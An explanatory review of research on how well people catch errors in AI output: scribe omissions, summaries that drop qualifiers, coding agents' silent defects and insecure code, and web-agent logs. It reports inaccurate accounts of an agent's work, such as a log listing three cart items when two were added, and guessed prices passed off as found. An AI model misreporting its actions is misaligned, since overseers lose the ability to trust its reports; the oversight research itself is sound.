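An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the doctor reviews and signs. Auditors can compare the draft with a transcript of the visit.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes. Omissions, such as failing to record that a patient gets up at night to urinate, made up 84% of the errors. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six, depending on the product. Doctors rated 5% of the omissions as serious, compared with 19% of the hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation). But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors.

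In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, but the two percentages have different denominators.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors checked | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
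| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Could change diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected | 84 | 286 |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, although one missing fact may account for several transcript sentences. The percentages make them look a little over twice as common.

Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, a company that makes AI scribes, so this was not an independent audit. The 450 notes came from 18 versions of their own prompts and workflow. Other researchers report much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

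Much of that range may come from how strictly the auditors count. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. An AI model listed possible errors, then the same model and one from another company tried to refute them. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes, and a doctor who reviewed 21 of the surviving errors agreed with 20. Some notes described a physical examination when the consultation was by telephone. On a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard of review.

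### What 31 physicians noticed in their own notes

The audits examined drafts, so they don't show what doctors catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and assessed 356 of the drafts themselves. The physicians found an omission in 64 of those drafts (18%) and a hallucination in 41 (11.5%).

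Physicians in the survey reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included. They answered from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and their answers were not checked against recordings. In one reported case, the draft left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. A physician who had forgotten that part of the conversation would have reported no omission, and the draft would have counted as complete.

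Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the drafts were free from significant errors, but their data show only that physicians noticed no significant error in 94.7% of them. The survey recorded omissions in 64 of the 356 drafts. Suppose each affected draft had one omission. The true number of affected drafts would then be about 91 if physicians noticed 70% of the omissions, and 320 if they noticed 20%.

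Subtracting the errors physicians reported from those found in an audit does not give a reliable estimate of how many they missed. Physicians in the pilot reported omissions in 18% of notes. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues found omissions in only 15.4%, so the subtraction gives a negative number. Draper and colleagues found a median of at least one omission per consultation for every product, which means at least half of those notes had one. With their figure, the subtraction implies that physicians missed omissions in at least 32% of notes.

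Neither result measures how often physicians notice omissions, because the products, patients and definitions all differ. The physicians counted as missing what they would have written themselves. Draper and colleagues counted clinical details that were mentioned in the conversation but missing from the note, and Fox and colleagues counted only omissions that survived a hostile review. To measure a detection rate, someone would have to compare the same notes the physicians checked with a record of what was said.

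The mix of errors also doesn't settle which kind physicians miss more. In the pilot, physicians reported omissions about one and a half times as often as hallucinations, while the audits by Draper and Asgari found roughly ten times as many omissions as hallucinations. That could mean physicians miss omissions more often. But the pilot counted drafts and the audits counted errors, so a draft with five omissions counted only once in the pilot.

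The 356 assessments may also overstate how well physicians catch errors in ordinary review. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and a survey that asks about omissions reminds people to think about them, a reminder that didn't come with the other 7,189 notes.

### Errors that survive the doctor's signature

No study of AI scribes appears to have compared signed notes with recordings of the visits, which would be the most direct test of whether doctors miss errors. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors use scribes, argues that the published evidence doesn't show whether doctors are competent at reviewing these notes or whether they do it at all.

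The nearest equivalent is an older paper, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, which counts the errors in dictated notes after speech recognition, after correction by a professional transcriptionist, and after the doctor signed them. In 83 office notes, the transcriptionists left 128 errors, and 53 remained after signing. In 75 discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay, they left 195, and 163 remained. The doctors' review removed 59% of these errors from the office notes but only 16% from the discharge summaries. The percentages for missing words alone were almost the same.

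Most of these errors were slips in ordinary English, which a busy doctor may notice but not correct. The doctors had also dictated the text themselves, so they knew what it should say. An AI scribe's notes are probably harder to check, because the software generates the wording and leaves out some of what was said.

### Looking for omissions with the source at hand

One small study, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measures how many omissions clinicians find in AI summaries. Three clinicians reviewed summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the full source in front of them. They highlighted every source sentence they considered important but missing from the summary, then edited the summary. None of the omissions were planted. GPT-5 had listed them by deciding which source sentences were important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and then identifying which of those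 the AI summary didn't cover.

In the 38 reviews without aid, the clinicians highlighted 50% of the omissions on average. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%.

The reviewers missed half of the omissions even though they knew to look for them, had the source open, and spent an average of 11 minutes on each document, longer than a British GP appointment. However, they had never met the patients. A doctor checking a note of their own visit remembers some of what was said, so the result applies best to summaries of records that the reader hasn't read.

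The 50% may overstate how well the clinicians spotted omissions, because they highlighted so many sentences. They marked an average of 33 per document, and only 15% of those were on GPT-5's list. Their reading times imply that a typical document had about 80 sentences. Someone who marked 33 of 80 sentences at random would be expected to mark about 40% of the omissions, so the clinicians were not much better than chance at finding those on the list.

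When two clinicians labelled a sample of documents sentence by sentence, they agreed with GPT-5 on what counted as an omission almost as well as they agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores for consultations were 0.66 with GPT-5 and 0.72 between clinicians. For hospital stays, they were 0.80 and 0.85. This supports the list of omissions, though it could still contain mistakes because what belongs in a summary is partly a matter of taste. The study had only three reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, so it can't show how often clinicians in general miss omissions. It does show that trained readers can miss them even with the source next to the summary.

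The number of omissions people report also depends on whether they or software search for them. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions across 147 AI summaries of patient charts, or about one for every three summaries. In their own test, software listed ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. The two tests used different summaries, and people may accept suggestions too readily. Still, recognising a missing fact on a short list is much easier than finding it in a hospital record.

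The few direct comparisons show no clear difference in how often people miss omissions and false statements, although *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. In *CARE*, the unaided clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences, close to the share of omissions they highlighted. These figures aren't quite comparable, because one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and could have removed a false sentence without noticing it was false. The doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients also missed harmful omissions about as often as factual errors, though there were only two of each.

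Those clinicians had the source, or the patient's message, in front of them. In everyday use, people can sometimes spot a false statement without checking the source. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described correcting a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. A doctor who knows the patient will notice that error. If an AI scribe left out a transplant the patient did have, the note would still read normally. The main problem with omissions may therefore be that nothing prompts people to check.

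### How clinicians' own summaries compare

An AI summary with errors may still be as good as the one a person would have written. Shemtob and colleagues tested this with 70 simulated records. A doctor and GPT-4 each wrote a summary of about 100 words for every record, and three other doctors, who could see the full record, rated both. The raters reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

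Those totals come from 70 summaries and 210 ratings of each kind, so the raters reported roughly one inaccuracy for every six summaries. But these, too, are only the errors that the raters noticed. Each rater had 60 summaries to judge at seven minutes a record, which was a strong reason to skim. The similar totals show that AI and doctors were equally accurate only if the raters were as good at spotting AI's mistakes as doctors' mistakes. The raters weren't supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly 90% of the time, so they may have read the two kinds differently.

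The raters also judged that GPT-4's summaries were less likely than the doctors' to omit something important. This may be partly because GPT-4 was less selective. The raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings of the doctors' summaries and 40% of ratings of GPT-4's.

Clinicians' own notes also leave things out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox et al.) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones, and more than half of all discrepancies in the British set were missing facts. This is a harsh standard, because a concise note can reasonably leave out much of a conversation.

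An AI-written medical note with several omissions may be at least as complete as the one a doctor would have written. But doctors decide at least some of what to leave out of their own notes, and may remember it at the next appointment. When they sign an AI note, they may not know that anything is missing.

### Research summaries that drop a qualifier

An AI summary can turn a true statement into an unsupported one by leaving out a few words. Suppose a paper reports that an inhaler reduced attacks over twelve weeks in adults with mild asthma, and an AI summarizes this as "the inhaler reduces asthma attacks." The summary seems to cover children, severe asthma and years of use, none of which the trial tested.

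This error is hard to catch, even for a reader who checks the source. Unlike a made-up citation, the claim leads to a real paper about the inhaler, with a result that appears to confirm it. The reader has to compare the scope of the claim with the scope of the result to see the problem.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared AI summaries of scientific abstracts and articles with the original texts and with summaries written by experts. They found that the AI systems tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise, according to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). The comparison didn't test readers, so it doesn't show how often people notice these errors.

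Readers' trust in a summary is a poor substitute for checking it against the source. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related field to rate research abstracts. The participants gave the best ratings, including for trustworthiness, to abstracts that an AI had rewritten from the human original. But they rated how the abstracts read without checking them against the full papers, and removing an abstract's qualifiers can make it read better.

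## Programs that pass their checks and are still wrong

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, which readers of an AI-written summary can't do. They can also write automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the right answers. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program can pass every test and still silently give wrong results on other inputs.

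Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often programmers find such defects. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program files by itself. In each task the agent wrote one function, such as one to add up members' charges or list who attended a class. For each participant, two functions were correct, two had a planted silent defect, and two had a planted defect that made the supplied tests fail.

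Participants could hand in a function only after it passed the supplied tests, which they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

### Why most tests miss the billing defect

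In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version left out the refunds as well. With invented amounts, three possible tests would come out like this:

| Test input | Right total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
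| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

A programmer who runs the second test has thought about the requirements and checked one of them, but doesn't know whether the code handles refunds correctly. Only the third test exposes the defect, and the programmer still has to realise that the total should be zero, because $40 looks like an ordinary bill. A programmer could also find the defect by reading the code and noticing that it treats refunds and cancellations the same way.

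Billing was nevertheless the easiest of the six silent defects.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats capital letters as different when it sorts | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Put waiting-list requests in order | Keeps the first request it reads from each member, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
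| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Two readings from one machine, the newer one second | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Merges back-to-back classes too | One class that ends exactly when the next starts | 1 of 12 |

With only 11 or 12 people per task, the order of the middle rows could easily be chance, but the gap between 75% for billing and 8% for the overlapping classes is too large for that. Most people know from shopping what a refund should do to a bill. The defect in the class schedule is a single character, "less than or equal to" where the program needed "less than", and people will test for it only if they wonder what happens when one class ends at the minute the next begins.

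The overall 39% is therefore an average over six particular defects, and six others could have produced a very different figure. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the wide spread hadn't shown up in their pilot.

### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed how far the checking went in each of the 71 cases from the participants' messages, test runs and edits, and used video where these were unclear.

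| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant received a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through these stages, at least one of them by reading the code.

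Early failures accounted for 29 of the 43 unresolved defects. In six of these cases participants relied on the supplied tests alone, and in the other 23 their extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. A reminder to check the work would probably have done little for most of these people, since they were already checking but lacked an idea of what might be wrong.

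One participant explained that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", so they tried that case. Another mostly copied the task's instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases. That can work, but it relies on the agent to find the weak spots in its own code.

In five cases participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it, like someone who runs the refund test, sees $40 and moves on. In four others they recognised the defect but failed to repair it, so they noticed slightly more of the silent defects than they fixed. They noticed between 42% and 45%, depending on how one counts the two resolved outside the main sequence.

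These middle stages depend on one researcher's reading of the logs. A second researcher labeled about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The result for whether the finished program still contained the defect is much more reliable.

### Confidence after a miss

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their programs worked. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the silent defect remained. Average confidence was 4.5 for billing, where most people found the defect, and 4.1 for the class schedule, where one person in twelve did.

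Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative, averaging 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved only one of the two silent defects rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they resolved. The rating was useful only for comparing one person's tasks, because people who generally called themselves thorough didn't check more than others.

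Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. This is partly because anyone who finds a defect then has to fix it and test again, so the difference doesn't show that participants should have slowed down. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Billing took the least time on average, and the class schedule took about two and a half minutes more.

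Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Participants rated their own level, and only six called themselves beginners and seven advanced, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger. Even the advanced programmers left more than four in ten defects unresolved, in functions short enough to read in full. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

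The resolution rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the last three, and one said that an unexpected failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The share who did extra checking stayed at about 91%, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. All participants got this feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.2 to 4.1.

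### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall evidence that a failed test makes programmers more suspicious of what the agent produces next. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

Timing may matter, though. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they handled a correct function in between. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people resolved each defect, so harder tasks don't seem to explain it. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people alert for a short time and that a single success can end that alertness.

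The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and the paper rightly calls the result suggestive. Its figures are also inconsistent, since 40 per cent of the 35 defects that followed a visible failure is 14, but the counts for the two sets of tasks, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing case belongs with the six people, they resolved 2 of 11, and the difference between the two sets of tasks is no longer significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.14).

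Fading alertness also doesn't explain such a low figure well. If the six people had only lost their extra alertness, they should have resolved about 39%, like the people who hadn't yet encountered a failure in that round. They did far worse. Perhaps seeing the agent succeed after a failure made them more trusting than they had been at the start, or perhaps the result was chance, since there were only six of them.

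### Judging statements of what code should do

Checking code takes long enough that some researchers have proposed giving people something shorter to review. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for example that a list is in alphabetical order. If the assertion is false when the program runs, the computer reports an error. If an AI system writes assertions along with the program, the user could review a few short assertions and let the computer check the program's results against them. But the user then has to be able to tell whether the assertions are right.

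Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this on 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant judged ten assertions, shown next to the function and a description of its purpose. They were told to assume the function was right and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the assertions, so the errors were the AI's own, but the researchers selected them and balanced correct and incorrect assertions.

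Participants were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. In other words, they accepted about half of the incorrect ones. Since each judgement was a plain yes or no, the figures give a hit rate of 0.490 and a false-alarm rate of 0.261:

d' = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.03 − (−0.64) ≈ 0.6

That figure is rough because it pools everyone's answers, but it is only about half the 1.1 for the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos. Participants also tended to accept assertions, approving 62% of them when about half were correct.

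The gap between the two kinds of judgement was widest for a function that returns the items two lists share, each listed once. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, while 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised that it was wrong.

The incorrect assertion computes the expected answer by keeping every item in the first list that also appears in the second. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion's expected answer is 1, 1 because it keeps both copies, so the check fails. The assertion passes on both worked examples in the function's description because neither has a repeated item in its first list, so finding the error took a test that nobody had supplied, as it did with the refunds.

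A programmer who trusts this assertion could change a function that already works in order to "fix" it. But the error would show up the first time someone entered a list with a repeated item, because the assertion would fail. The programmer would then know that either the function or the assertion was wrong.

Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether their judgements were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Participants only had to give a verdict here, so time spent on repairs can't explain the difference. Some of the extra time may still have gone to working out exactly what was wrong after they became suspicious.

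Evidence from a smaller group of ten programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, gives some support to that reading. In 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. If people look for counterexamples mainly when they already doubt a statement, they will rarely test a plausible one this way.

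Overall, participants judged assertions no more accurately when a comment described them in plain English. They did worse with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with comments that matched it exactly. For example, an incomplete comment might say that the result is sorted and contains only shared items, but not that each item appears once. With incomplete comments, participants were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no comment, though this difference may be due to chance. They were more confident with the incomplete comments, at 4.25 against 3.99.

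Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI-written statements, or that finding a flaw in a logical statement may be harder than confirming a sound one. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody judged the same assertions attributed to a human author. Programming experience made no measurable difference, whereas it did in the study of silent defects.

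### Security flaws in working code

A security flaw can go unnoticed through a lot of ordinary use. For example, a web page that looks up students by name might paste whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. The page will work for most names, but an attacker can type part of a command and change what the database does, which is called SQL injection. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that over 70% of the working code that AI agents wrote in its tests had flaws an attacker could exploit. AI systems have improved since, but the result shows that the fact that a program works is weak evidence that it is secure.

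Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on what people do with such code (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). They gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, and the other 14 worked without one. The group with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. When the task was to add a digital signature to a message, 3% of their solutions were secure, compared with 21% in the other group.

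People with the assistant also rated their own solutions as more secure. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating for having solved the task securely was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. One participant received signing code that worked but was insecure, and fixed a missing line. The participant then wrote tests that checked whether the code worked, but not whether it was secure, and submitted it when the tests passed.

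The evidence that the assistant made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant. After Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference in security wasn't significant on any single task, and for all tasks together it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

Most later studies have not found that AI makes code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a website where users log in and manage a list of links. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version and a third used no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average security score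 out of five was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid one, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure storage of passwords | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Visitors can plant code that runs in other people's browsers | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Another website can send requests in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
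| Poor checks on what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini users did better on the two flaws that developers working alone already avoided most often. Nearly everyone, with or without AI, left the website open to forged requests. These figures count flaws in finished programs, so some developers may have known about a flaw and decided not to spend more time on a $60 job.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers each complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, and another without it. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet none of their solutions was fully secure. After each task, they rated whether they had solved it securely. They said they had not after 3 of the 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without, a difference that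 could be due to chance. The researchers applied a strict standard, counting a program with a single flaw as insecure and a neutral answer as a failure to recognise the problem.

In one task, the program had to open a secure connection to a server. All 44 programs connected, but none checked that the server's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, belonged to the server the program meant to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could therefore intercept the traffic, and the connection would look normal to the developer.

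Few developers raised security with Copilot, and only two clearly did so on their own initiative. One of the two asked for a security review of working code, received advice that included storing credentials securely, and finished the task without changing anything.

Researchers can test more directly whether people accept insecure code by planting it themselves. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) gave ten professional developers a code generator that suggested insecure solutions to three tasks. Depending on the flaw, seven to nine of them kept the suggestion. They typically skimmed the code, checked that it did what the task required and submitted it. But of ten other developers who had no AI tool, nine also left their database code open to SQL injection.

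Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026, *Helpful or Harmful?*) are preparing a study of security repairs that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight PhD students, two of the 16 repairs made without AI were of this kind, as were none of the 16 made with it. The pilot is far too small to show a difference, but it is another example of people writing such code without AI.

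Automation bias therefore can't fully explain the missed flaws. Developers who worked alone left out the certificate check just as consistently as those with Copilot, presumably because many of them didn't know that the program needed it. Copilot did help more developers get a program to run. In Mousavi and colleagues' harder task, reading a user's Gmail account with permission, 10 of 22 developers produced a working program without Copilot and 20 of 22 did with it, but none of those 30 programs was secure.

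## Prices and facts gathered by a web agent

A web agent opens pages, clicks and types in a browser by itself, then returns an answer and a log of its steps. Its user can't check the answer by running it, as a programmer can with a coding agent's code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each to see whether users can find errors from such a log. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft Research, and the errors were ones the agent had made itself.

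### What an aquarium pass saves

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, much as people might leave an agent working while they do something else. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium in a year by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

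The sum itself is simple:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − annual pass

The Seattle Aquarium lets in children aged three and under for free, so the two-year-old doesn't need a ticket, but the five-year-old does. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the five-year-old's ticket price and used an estimate. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. With so few people, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

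Two other choices also change the answer. The aquarium charges Washington residents a different price, for which every adult must show proof of address. It also charges more on busy days, and buying at least two weeks ahead saves up to 20%. The price of the pass stays the same throughout. With invented prices and a $250 pass, the saving could come out like this:

| Tickets used in the sum | Adult | Child | Saving |
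|---|---|---|---|
| Non-residents on busy days | $40 | $30 | $190 |
| The same, with the child's price guessed | $40 | $25 | $170 |
| Washington residents on busy days | $35 | $25 | $130 |
| Non-residents on quiet days | $34 | $24 | $118 |

None of these totals looks wrong by itself.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so none of the ten answers counted as wrong was wrong only because of where the family lived or which day they visited. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Three participants noticed that the price changed from day to day. One wanted the average price, one wanted the highest, and one wanted to count only weekends.

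The agent's assumption that the family were not residents is odd, since a family that visits an aquarium four times a year probably lives nearby. In a similar task about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. The layout of each website seems to have determined which assumption the agent made, since the museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas aquarium visitors have to tick a box to claim residency.

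Checking the source doesn't reliably expose this kind of hidden assumption. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The teacher confirms that the price matches the website and buys the tickets, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that all the pupils were state residents.

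### Three items in the log, two in the cart

Another task in the first study was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

An agent's log is mostly the agent's own description of its actions. If the agent tries to add an item to a cart and doesn't detect that the click failed, the log can still list the item as added. A user won't find the mistake by comparing the final answer with the log, because both contain it, but could find it by checking the cart.

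Even an accurate log is tedious to check. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded runs by older web agents. A run took 12 steps on average, but a reader needed only about three to verify the answer. The rest were steps such as page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Many participants in the first study focused on the final result, or opened the log only when something in the result looked unlikely. This can catch an absurd total, but it may miss a child's ticket priced $5 too low, because that error changes the saving by only $20.

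Three participants had concerns about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One saw that it wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This participant voiced the doubt before anyone had revealed an error, unlike the people who judged shopping and travel plans.

### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the long log with three shorter displays, though participants could still open the log. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked off those the agent had met according to its log, and listed the agent's assumptions.

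Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

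The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but the study can't show that the display was the reason, because each display had its own questions and some were probably harder than others. One wrong answer shown with the list named five gyms near a museum when only two qualified. One shown with the flowchart linked to the wrong set of dog genome files, an error most people would struggle to spot with any display. The gap between the best and worst displays was six verdicts out of 23.

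The scoring also differed between displays. Participants could say that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that response as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display, but for only one of the two wrong answers in each of the other displays.

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

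In the aquarium task, a sensible process is to look up the price of a pass, look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract. But a summary of those steps can look the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. A reasonable process is therefore good evidence of a sound plan, but much weaker evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

Looking at the agent's process does help people notice errors when a step is missing. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant rejected the answer after noticing that the process included no check of whether the reviewers had children.

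A larger experiment suggests that seeing the process isn't always harmful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge AI answers to difficult exam problems, half of them wrong. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw the reasoning trace, the text the AI generated while working towards it. The trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. This doesn't fit the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, but the figures are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

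People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers as correct, and their verdicts were right 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and their verdicts were right 67% of the time. A convincing trace may have persuaded them, or they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

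Taking part in the process doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights. Letting users edit the plan and step in as the agent carried it out could improve the results, but their trust still didn't match whether the outcome was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong.

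### Faster checks and more confident misses

The third study tested the list of requirements and assumptions more fairly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked each item on the list to the relevant screenshot and part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and the researchers balanced the questions across the two displays. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web themselves, with a soft limit of five minutes per question.

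| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when they missed the error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here the two average times differ by 41 seconds, about two thirds of their standard deviation of 62 seconds.

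The small rise in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers, two with the ordinary log and none with the new display. The paper's percentages and averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display.

The other two effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes zero. The interval for confidence after a miss runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and is based on 11 misses with each display.

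The *HANSEL* experiment supports the overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues built a display that opens the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer themselves. When the agent was wrong, they succeeded 68% of the time with the live pages and 61% with an ordinary display of links and steps, a difference of two answers out of 28. With the live pages, they took 130 seconds instead of 168 on the tasks they got right, and their average confidence across all tasks was 6.1 out of 7 instead of 4.8.

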